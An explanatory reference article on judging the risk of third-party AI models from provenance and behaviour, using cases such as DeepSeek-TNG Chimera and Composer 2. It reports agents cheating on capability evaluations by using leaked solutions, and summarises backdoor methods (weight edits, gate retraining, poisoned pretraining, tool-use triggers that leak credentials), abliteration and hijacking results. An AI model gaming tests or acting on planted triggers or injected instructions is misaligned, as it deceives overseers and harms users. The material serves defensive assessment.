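# Assessing the risk of third-party AI models from their behaviour in deployment and their development provenance

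## What does it mean to assess a model that someone else built?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training the program on data. Few organisations train their own. Most download a model that somebody else trained, or send requests to a service that runs one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* analyses 1.86 million models available on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. A third-party model is one that the organisation using it did not develop. The adopting organisation is the one deciding whether and how to use it.

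A buyer can, at least in principle, check ordinary software by reading its source code or rebuilding the program from it, but trained weights allow neither. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that nobody can infer a model's behaviour from its weights alone, and that repeating the same training yields different weights, so an outsider has no exact copy to compare against. The adopting organisation therefore has to work from two bodies of evidence. Deployment behaviour is what people observe the model do in actual use, with real users, data and tools; tests before adoption give a partial preview of it. Development provenance is all the evidence on how the model came about: its developer, data, parent models, training steps and later changes.

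Adopters often start with little of this. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 2026) reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the figure illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

### From the training run to the server

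DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera, a model with 671 billion parameters, is a good example because several parties contributed to it. Its history begins at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In pretraining, a developer starts from untrained weights and adjusts them over a very large body of text until the model predicts text well. Only a small number of organisations can afford this. The developer's tracking software logs the data versions, settings and test results. Nobody can regenerate that log by running the training again, so Cesarano and Monperrus call it the only authoritative account of how the weights arose. Outsiders see only the part of the log that the developer publishes.

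The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by further training the base version of its V3 model. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on file called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact base model it was trained with. A developer can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. In each case, a complete record would name the parent model, the new data and, for distillation, the teacher.

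At this point a second organisation enters. In TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025), the German consultancy announced a model with three parents, DeepSeek's R1-0528, R1 and V3-0324. TNG had merged them. Merging combines the weights of existing models without any new training. In its simplest form it is a weighted average:

merged weights = a₁ × (weights of parent 1) + a₂ × (weights of parent 2) + a₃ × (weights of parent 3), where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

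TNG used a finer-grained method that it calls Assembly of Experts. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can merge models on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard were made by merging. A merged model inherits from each parent separately, so a complete history of this model has to follow three branches.

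TNG Technology Consulting's model card for its earlier merged model, *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025), lists the parent models, how they were combined and the release date. For limitations and risks, the firm asks readers to follow guidelines that Microsoft wrote for MAI-DS-R1, a different model based on DeepSeek's.

A model card is the main public record that accompanies a shared model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists its fields: the base model, the relation to it (adapter, merge, quantised copy or fine-tune), the training datasets, the licence and the evaluation results. The uploader supplies nearly all of this information. Cisco, the network equipment company, warns that an uploader can describe a model as "trained from scratch" when it is a modified copy of another.

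People also have reason to quantise a model as large as Chimera, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes; at 4 bits, they take up half that. Quantisation loses some precision, and the compressed copy often has the same name as the original. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends that uploaders link such a copy to its parent and document the difference in performance. Registry operators or volunteers with no connection to the developer often make these copies. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) found no record of a functional test on the registry pages or in the file metadata she examined.

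Someone other than the builder may also repackage a model. On Hugging Face, an account named TVS759 hosts its own upload of Chimera, where the text of TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera* still opens with "We present our new". The upload may be an innocent copy, but the model card is not enough to establish whether the files were altered. An assessor can check this by comparing the hashes of the two uploads. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so if the hashes match, the files are identical.

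Finally, the adopting organisation downloads the artefact and loads it on its own servers. The artefact consists of the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) and any code shipped with them. From then on, the organisation is responsible for keeping the record. It can note the hash of what it installed, but the hash authenticates only the file, so it would still match if an intruder had tampered with the training at DeepSeek.

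Few people trace a model's ancestry back to its start. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. To verify a base model, 40% of users relied on tags and model cards, while 14.7% audited the model or inspected its weights. The researchers invited roughly 1,840 users, and about one in twenty answered. Those who did may well care more about the subject than the rest.

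### The model, the system and who runs it

Employees and customers use a model as part of a system, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines as the result of integrating a model into an application with an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. The same model can be part of many systems with different risks. A filter may block or rewrite answers, a retrieval component adds documents to the model's input, and a tool connection lets the model's output trigger actions in other software. Even the program that runs the weights can slightly change the numerical results. Testing the model alone therefore gives weak evidence about the system, and an organisation that changes a filter or prompt after testing is no longer using the system it tested, even though the weights are the same.

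Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The organisation can use a hosted model only through a service run by the developer or another provider. The same weights can be available both ways. For example, TNG published Chimera's weights under the permissive MIT licence, and OpenRouter's *TNG: DeepSeek R1T2 Chimera* lists the model as a service. If the organisation downloads the weights, it can inspect the files, freeze the version and disconnect the machine from the internet. If it uses the service, it sees inputs and outputs, and has to trust that the provider runs the weights it names. A provider can also replace the model without changing its name, and the customer may be unable to return to the old one.

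### Threat assessment, benchmark, questionnaire

A threat assessment is a structured judgement of who or what could cause harm through a model, how likely that is and how much damage it could do. Suppose an insurer wants Chimera to summarise claims letters. Someone upstream might have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A claimant might write instructions to the model into a letter. Or the model might leave out an important sentence without anyone intending harm. How much any of this matters depends on whether a clerk reads the summary or a payment system acts on it. If p is the probability of a given harm over a year and d is the damage, the expected loss is p × d. Because p is rarely known, most assessments use grades such as low or severe.

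In one example of the format, Hurel and colleagues map six types of model access against seven categories of security risk, including model theft and model manipulation, and give indicative severity ratings. They were studying the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models. An adopter can use the layout but not the ratings, because the ratings came from workshops on that narrower problem.

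A capability benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, such as the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval+. The score is the same whether the model will write a hobbyist's scripts or a bank's payment code, and it doesn't show who might want to misuse the model. It can inform a threat assessment, since an incompetent model causes harm too, but it covers only a small part of one.

An ordinary vendor questionnaire has a different gap because it covers the supplier, whereas much of the risk in a downloaded model is in the file. It asks about encryption, staff access, certifications and past breaches, which are reasonable questions for a company that will receive the organisation's data. It also relies on the supplier for answers, and for an open-weight model there may be nobody to fill in the form. TVS759, for example, seems unlikely to do so.

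### How each kind of evidence misleads alone

Patodiya's study shows that a model can have excellent provenance records and still not work. She tested all 305 eligible files from 15 lines of models that can write code in the official library of Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally. Seven produced text at normal speed and did not crash, but six of them solved none of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks and the seventh solved only six. For five of the seven, Patodiya compressed the developers' original weights herself, following the recipe indicated by the files' metadata, and every block of weights matched. Nobody had corrupted or swapped these five files, so a reviewer who checked only their origins would have passed them all.

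The compression was at fault. Four of the five were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Patodiya added a calibration step, which uses sample text to estimate which rounding errors matter most, three of those four versions went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113. Such failures are uncommon, and all seven were in heavily compressed copies of models with at most four billion parameters. A few test questions would have revealed any of them.

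Composer 2 is the opposite case. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched this coding model in March 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Users then noticed references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. When they pressed Cursor, it confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and described an authorised commercial partnership.

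The gap matters even if nobody finds a defect in Composer 2. A customer who had a policy on Kimi models, or had heard of a flaw in K2.5, could not have told from the score that either was relevant to Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining and reinforcement learning (training by reward) from an existing model. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, but however much training Cursor did, it started from Moonshot's weights.

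### Six categories of supply-chain information

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a paper from Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, distinguishes six categories of information about where a model comes from. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a small mathematics and coding model, illustrates most of them.

1. Organisational attribution covers who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model. NVIDIA, the American chip company, released this one.
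2. Model-weight provenance is the chain of earlier models and transformations behind the weights. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA names a distilled DeepSeek model as its starting point. DeepSeek had based that model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as NVIDIA notes in its own catalogue, so the chain runs through three companies.
3. Data provenance concerns the sources of the training and evaluation data and what people did to them. NVIDIA published the mathematics dataset it used for reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, the successor to Cursor's model, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.
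4. Model-mediated training influence means other models that generated training text, labels, critiques or rewards. For one of DeepSeek's distilled models, NVIDIA gives the training data as 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1.
5. Operational control is the power to host, update, monitor or switch off a deployed model. Moonshot developed Kimi K2.5 and Cursor modified it, but Cursor reached it through a platform that a third company, Fireworks, hosts. An organisation that runs AceReason-Nemotron-7B on its own machines holds this control itself.
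6. Behavioural characteristics are similarities that people can measure between models, such as the resemblance Chang and colleagues found between some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models and Alibaba's Qwen family.

The last category is narrow because Chang and colleagues treat behaviour as a clue to a model's ancestry, while an adopter mostly wants to know whether the behaviour is safe and useful. The distinction between weight provenance and training influence is also blurry. The paper counts formal distillation as provenance and training on synthetic text alone as influence, but training on 800,000 samples curated with R1 could plausibly count as either.

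Chang and colleagues reserve the term "model provenance" for the derivation history of the weights. This reference calls that lineage, and keeps "development provenance" for the whole account of how a model came about. Ajibode and colleagues likewise treat lineage as one part of provenance. For the exact boundary, Cisco has published a Model Provenance Constitution, under which two models have a link if at least one of these conditions holds:

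- training of one began from the trained weights of the other;
- one learned from the other by distillation;
- one is a mechanical transformation of the other, for example by quantisation or merging;
- the two are byte-for-byte copies;
- any sequence of such steps connects them.

A shared name or design is not enough to link two models under these rules. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, for example, are not linked, although Meta released both under one family name.

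In doubtful cases, Cisco's rule is to declare two models unrelated, because a false accusation of copying does immediate harm. That rule suits licence disputes, but an organisation adopting a model has reason to be more cautious. If nobody can establish where the model came from, the assessment should treat its ancestry as unresolved and not record "no proven link" as "independent".

An answer in one category also cannot make up for a missing answer in another. If the insurer runs Chimera on an isolated machine, DeepSeek cannot read the claims letters, change the model or turn it off, which removes most worries about remote access. But all of Chimera's weights still descend from DeepSeek's, and they may retain whatever DeepSeek's training put there.

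## What can go wrong with an adopted model?

Problems can arise at any stage of a model's history, and each kind leaves evidence in a different place. For example, malicious code is stored in the model's files and runs before the model answers any prompts, while a backdoor is in the weights and may affect the model's behaviour only when a particular phrase appears. Assessors who understand how a problem works can tell where to look for it and which checks won't detect it.

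### Code that runs when the model loads

The simplest threat is malicious code in the files a model comes in. This code can do harm whatever the model has learned, and the attacker only needs to upload the file somewhere and have somebody download it. Some file formats for weights, including Python's pickle and older PyTorch files, can hold code as well as numbers, and the computer runs that code when it loads the file. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a security vendor's review, gives the example of a pickle file that opens a remote connection to the attacker's machine when loaded. Containers, which bundle weights with the software that runs them, can include a malicious start-up script.

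Testing a model's answers does not help detect malicious code in its files. The weights may be a good copy of a popular model, and the code has already run by the time the tester types the first question. An assessor can instead scan the files, read any scripts that come with them, prefer formats that store only numbers, and open the model for the first time on an isolated machine with no credentials on it. If the file opens a network connection while loading, the assessor needs to find out why.

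### Files that change on the way

Someone who takes over a publisher's account, build system or storage can replace the weights there. Someone without that access can still upload a modified copy under a similar name, and whether the TVS759 upload of Chimera is such a copy remains an open question. The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, and the customer has no file to compare.

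If a downloaded file's hash matches the publisher's, the file is the one the publisher released. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a legitimate quantised copy also has a different hash from the original. To tell a legitimate conversion from an attack, the assessor can repeat the conversion from the publisher's weights and compare the two files, as Patodiya did with five of Ollama's files.

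A very small change to a model can add a backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, which implants a backdoor without retraining by changing fewer than ten dormant neurons (small computing units inside the model that rarely activate). The changed neurons detect a trigger, in one example a change of date, and make the model output an attacker's command. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, so someone who breaks into an organisation's systems could tamper with models it trained itself as well as third-party ones. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

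AI agents asked to audit the weights could spot the odd edits, but reliable detection required the original weights for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while implanting neurons makes large changes in a few places. An organisation without trusted original weights cannot make this comparison, however many behavioural tests it runs.

### Planted backdoors

The two rates that describe a backdoor are how often the harmful behaviour appears with the trigger and how often it appears without it. An attacker wants the first rate to be high and the second to be close to zero, because ordinary testing measures only the second.

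*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes planting a backdoor in a model for about $8. The company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that could already call tools, on 625 examples of tool use. Of these, 125 paired a trigger phrase with a command to fetch and run a script from an address the company controlled. The fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor. In testing, the model issued the harmful command on all 50 prompts that contained the trigger and made the correct tool call on all 50 that did not. ProjectDiscovery then connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which lets a model run commands on a developer's machine. The model handled ordinary requests normally, but sent out the project's credentials when the trigger phrase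 appeared.

The weights contained only an address, so whoever controls that address can change the script months after someone installs the model. Very few poisoned examples may be enough to make the trigger work. In an earlier version with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 made it work 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the training run.

For the backdoor to work, somebody also has to install the altered model and give it a coding agent's permissions, and the phrase has to reach it. ProjectDiscovery arranged both in its experiment. The test was also small. After 50 clean prompts without an error, a true error rate of nearly 6% would still be plausible, so the backdoor could be easier to notice in daily use than the perfect score suggests.

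The weakness does not seem to be limited to Qwen. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada started from five open-weight models with different designs and found it easy to make a model insert malicious code into chosen codebases.

BadEngram puts the backdoor in a newer part of the model. Some recent models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up according to short sequences of words or word fragments in the input. A gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the context, determines how much of the result enters the rest of the calculation. In simplified form:

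contribution of the memory = gate × (transformed values from the table)

DeepSeek proposed one such design, called Engram. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, has a related one. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) retrained only the parameters that control the gate and the transformation, which make up 0.019% of the Qwen model. They left the table and everything outside the memory unchanged.

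The researchers wanted to switch off the model's refusals whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They took harmful requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and put each request inside a standard prompt meant to get round refusals. They trained a separate altered model for each test set and tested it on requests that were not in its training data.

| Share of requests that got a harmful answer | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
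|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

On 100 harmless factual questions, one altered model scored 84% and the original 87%, a gap that few users would notice.

To find out how the attack works, the team also built a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters, whose parts they could swap. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time in this model, but only 0.32% of the time when they forced the gates shut. With the original gates and the altered values, the attack still worked 95.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% with the altered gates and the original values. So the harmful content in the tiny model lay mostly in the values. This work does not repeat the analysis on the full-sized Qwen model.

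The attacker needs a copy of the weights, the means to train part of them, and a way to get the altered file to users. Fogel and colleagues assumed the attacker could get the file to users. They also supplied a defensive program that checks the files against a list of hashes signed by the publisher. It rejected the altered Qwen model, but it would accept a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. They call the backdoor persistent because it survives saving and reloading, which is a much easier test than surviving further training.

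An attacker can also compromise a model before it is trained, by putting text on the web for its developer to collect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wrote 0.1% of that text themselves, to teach the models to associate a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as command-line agents. The models' benchmark scores matched those of models trained without the poisoned text.

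With a file path as the trigger, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a string of rare characters, it did so on 10.5%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − p)³², which reaches 92.7% when p is only about 8%. The attack therefore suits an attacker who can wait through repeated attempts. The 32-attempt rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion, although the experiments stopped at 4 billion.

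This attacker never accesses the developer's systems, but does need to get a lot of text into the training set. For this training set, 0.1% is 100 million tokens. Some effect remained at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. Hashes and signatures would all be valid, so only data provenance, or a test that happened to include the trigger, could reveal the attack.

A backdoor may need particular hardware as well as the right input to activate. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the security firm CertiK used small differences in how processors round numbers to make a model call tools only on particular hardware. An assessor who tests on one kind of processor and deploys on another could miss such a backdoor.

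### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Many organisations fine-tune a model before using it, but early research suggested that this may not remove a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues found in 2020 that backdoors in pretrained language models' weights could survive fine-tuning for another task. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that some backdoors persisted through several kinds of safety training. One of these was adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. It could make a model better at recognising its backdoor's trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises both results, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites the failure of safety training as a reason to work on detection.

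In more recent experiments, how well a backdoor survived fine-tuning depended a good deal on how the attacker made it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of a simple trigger to 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in a Llama model with 1 billion. Backdoors made by editing weights directly lasted better in larger models, but were weaker to begin with.

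*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. When the input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives it. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor, so the organisation doing the fine-tuning would have noticed nothing unusual. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining hardly weakened during later training. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the success rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last.

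Attackers can also prepare a backdoor for later training. Training changes a model's weights to improve the current task, and a backdoor fades if those changes happen to work against it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that adjusts an existing backdoor to reduce this conflict while keeping the same trigger.

Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender does not know. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping this also removes the first. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action instead. After the second step, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In models with several backdoors,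 the first step erased only about 36% of the original backdoors.

That is encouraging for a defence that needs no knowledge of the trigger. But the researchers could measure success only because they had planted the backdoors, and a real defender cannot measure it this way. Fine-tuning may well remove a crude backdoor, but an assessment should not count it as protection against an attacker who expected it.

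### Can a student model inherit one?

Distillation produces new weights, so a backdoor can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. According to *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Cheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can design triggers that transfer this way. Ordinary backdoors often don't transfer. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), backdoored teachers misbehaved on about 20% of prompts containing the trigger, while students distilled from them on clean data misbehaved on less than 6%. A rare trigger never appears in clean data, so the teacher's answers contain no sign of it. The same paper also describes a backdoor that did transfer.

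Whether a student model inherits a backdoor from its teacher can depend heavily on the method of distillation. A student can learn from the teacher's written answers alone, or it can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry far more information. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using teachers that refused to answer whenever a trigger made of common words was present. Students that saw only text refused 0% to 3% of triggered prompts. Students that matched probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 19% to 85.5%, depending on the model, although none had seen an example of the backdoor.

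DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from samples curated with R1, seem to belong to the safer group, but a second experiment suggests a limit to that safety. Sumit and colleagues put a trigger in 150 of 3,000 training prompts. Some students learned from a backdoored teacher. Others had no teacher and learned from answers that people had written, except that the answer to each triggered prompt was a fixed refusal. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students without a teacher still refused 87% to 93% of the time, because they had learned the backdoor from those 150 pairs of prompt and refusal. An attacker who can insert complete pairs into the training data may therefore not need a backdoored teacher. If a teacher writes all the answers, the attacker can't use this method, and the backdoor has to come through the teacher.

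The student's backdoor may also respond to different inputs than the teacher's does. Gemma teachers reacted to the trigger anywhere in the prompt, while their students reacted only when it came at the end. A test that places the trigger elsewhere could therefore detect the backdoor in the teacher but miss it in the student.

### Inherited flaws and lost safeguards

Much of what a model inherits from its parent involves no attacker. Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models on questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated prompts. One Gemma student's score rose from 29.3% to 35.9%. A smaller Qwen student's score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, but did not improve when its teacher had no benchmark training. A developer can therefore publish an inflated score without ever using the test questions, and searching the student's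 training data for those questions would find nothing.

A fine-tuned or merged model starts from its parents' weights, so assessors have even more reason to ask about the parents' known defects. CrowdStrike, for example, found that DeepSeek-R1, one of Chimera's parents, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain politically sensitive subjects. Chimera may not have inherited this flaw, but assessors who know its lineage know to test for it, which is the main practical use of lineage here.

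A child model can also lack protections its parent had. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's built-in protections while its performance on tasks stays intact. The warning is the two companies' guidance and gives adopters no rate to use in a risk estimate.

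Deliberate removal is better documented. ProjectDiscovery explains that abliteration finds the direction in the weights that corresponds to refusing and subtracts it. Hugging Face hosts abliterated versions of most popular open-weight models. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which such models had almost no guardrails left. Uploaders who remove safeguards on purpose often say so in the model's name, but someone who weakens them by accident, for example while training a model to summarise insurance claims, may not know. A score for summarising would not reveal the change, so the assessor has to put the same harmful requests to the parent and child models and compare how often each refuses.

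### Incidents outside the laboratory

Researchers planted all the backdoors described above in their own experiments. Criminals on public repositories have mostly used malicious code. According to TrendAI, the security company JFrog found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%. This share is a poor measure of the danger to a particular user, since one popular malicious upload can do more harm than hundreds that nobody downloads.

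The repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, for example, came with a script called loader.py, which on Windows started a chain of commands that downloaded a program and scheduled it to run at set intervals. Deleting the model did not delete the program. In a 2022 incident that TrendAI also lists, attackers exploited the name of torchtriton, a package that the machine-learning software PyTorch depended on, to collect information from users' machines. The danger in that case lay in the software around the weights, so the weights themselves could have been flawless.

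Repositories are also targets. During an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, an AI agent left files in public repositories. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, has analysed the files. Leaving files falls far short of altering a model, but an intruder who could overwrite other people's weights would have the access that Lazarus requires. One entry in TrendAI's list, from 2023, does concern backdoored models, which spread through container registries, but it names no victim.

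The shortage of known backdoor cases is only mildly reassuring, because victims of a successful backdoor have little to report. It does suggest that an organisation with limited time should deal with executable code first, since attackers already use it and the checks take little effort, and then compare the weights with a trusted original.

### Threats, causes and evidence

| Threat | Cause | Evidence that bears on it |
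|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in model files | Deliberate | File scans, a reading of any scripts, and a first load on an isolated machine. Good answers from the model prove nothing. |
| Artefact altered or repackaged after publication | Deliberate, or accidental if a conversion goes wrong | The publisher's hashes or signature; a repeated conversion; basic tests of competence. |
| Backdoor added to a finished model | Deliberate | Comparison with the original weights; the record of later changes. Behavioural tests help only if they include the trigger, on the right hardware. |
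| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Deliberate by an outsider, usually unknown to the developer | Data provenance and searches for triggers. Hashes and signatures cannot reveal it. |
| Safeguards lost through fine-tuning, merging or compression | Either | The same safety tests on parent and child; the list of modification steps. Task scores may look normal. |
| Flaws inherited from a parent or teacher | Usually accidental, though a parent's backdoor is deliberate | Lineage, the method of distillation, known defects of the parent, and tests aimed at those defects. |

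## What can tests before adoption show?

An organisation can test a model before adopting it by giving it prompts and tasks and scoring what it does. The score depends on the model, the software around it, the prompts and the scoring rule. A published score comes from someone else's set-up, so the adopter has to judge how closely that set-up resembles its own.

Testers use several kinds of test:

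- Performance tests count how many tasks the model completes correctly, as HumanEval+ does for programming.
- Jailbreak tests measure how often a user can get a model to give help that it normally refuses.
- Hijacking tests are for agents, which are models that act through tools. The tester hides hostile instructions in something the agent reads while working for an honest user, such as an email, and counts how often the agent follows them. Another name for this attack is indirect prompt injection.
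- Code security tests look for vulnerabilities in programs that the model writes.
- Bias and censorship tests change the subject of a prompt, or the people in it, and compare the answers.
- Cheating tests give an agent a task with an improper shortcut and count how often the agent takes it.

Which of these matter most depends on how the model is used. The insurer's clerks have little reason to jailbreak a model that summarises claims letters, but the letters come from strangers, so the insurer should care a good deal about hijacking. If the insurer put the same model in a public chatbot, it would have to worry about jailbreaks too.

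### Passing a test without doing the task

Performance scores are the easiest results to find, but they have become harder to trust because agents sometimes get the right result by cheating. A model may then appear to have an ability it lacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

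NIST, the US standards agency, describes one form of this, which it calls solution contamination: an agent solves a task with information that the testers did not mean it to have and that it would not have in a realistic setting. For example, it might find an existing fix for the bug it is supposed to repair. NIST's reviewers confirmed by hand every case they reported, but their software for searching the agents' transcripts can miss cases, so the true number may be higher.

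Benchmark design is partly to blame. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring design flaws in agent benchmarks from past incidents and turned them into a checklist for designers. They stress that cheating appears spontaneously in frontier models, without overfitting to the benchmark.

An adopter can avoid much of this by writing tasks from its own work and keeping them private. The insurer would learn more from a hundred old claims letters, with summaries that experienced clerks have approved, than from a public leaderboard. Private tasks also prevent the inflated scores that a student model can inherit from a teacher trained on benchmark questions. The agent should have no access to the answers or the scoring program, and someone should read a sample of the runs that passed.

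### DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation that combined several kinds of test. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

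| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. |
| Agent hijacking | Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. |
| Jailbreaking | With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. US models responded to 8%. |
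| Political narratives | DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so its hijacking and jailbreaking results are the best in the family. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials, all in a simulated environment.

A ratio such as "12 times" is hard to use in a threat assessment without the baseline rate. If the American models followed 1% of the malicious instructions, the DeepSeek agents followed 12%, and if the American rate was 5%, they followed 60%. Even 1% might be too high for an agent that can make payments. The jailbreaking figures are more useful because they are absolute rates, although they cover only one technique and an attacker can try many.

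Persistence makes a large difference. In a public contest that Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran with the UK institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results from a similar contest in November 2026, where the hardest model to break gave way on 0.3% of attempts. That sounds very safe, but if attempts were independent, somebody who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success:

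1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The CAISI results give the insurer a strong reason to run a hijacking test on Chimera, because two of the models tested, R1 and R1-0528, are parents of Chimera. The insurer can't infer Chimera's rate from them, because TNG mixed those weights with a third model's. The results also don't show that DeepSeek wanted its models to be easy to hijack, since less effort spent on safety training would produce the same numbers.

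The evaluation also has a political context. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the Secretary of Commerce calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to look carefully at which comparisons CAISI chose. Politics affects the results on misleading narratives more than those on phishing emails, because deciding that a narrative is misleading takes political judgement and checking whether an agent sent an email does not.

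Results like these also go out of date quickly. CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. An adopter can't infer from this capability finding whether V4 Pro resists hijacking better or worse than R1-0528.

### Kimi K3 and tests of hacking skill

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, measured how well the model could attack computer systems when told to.

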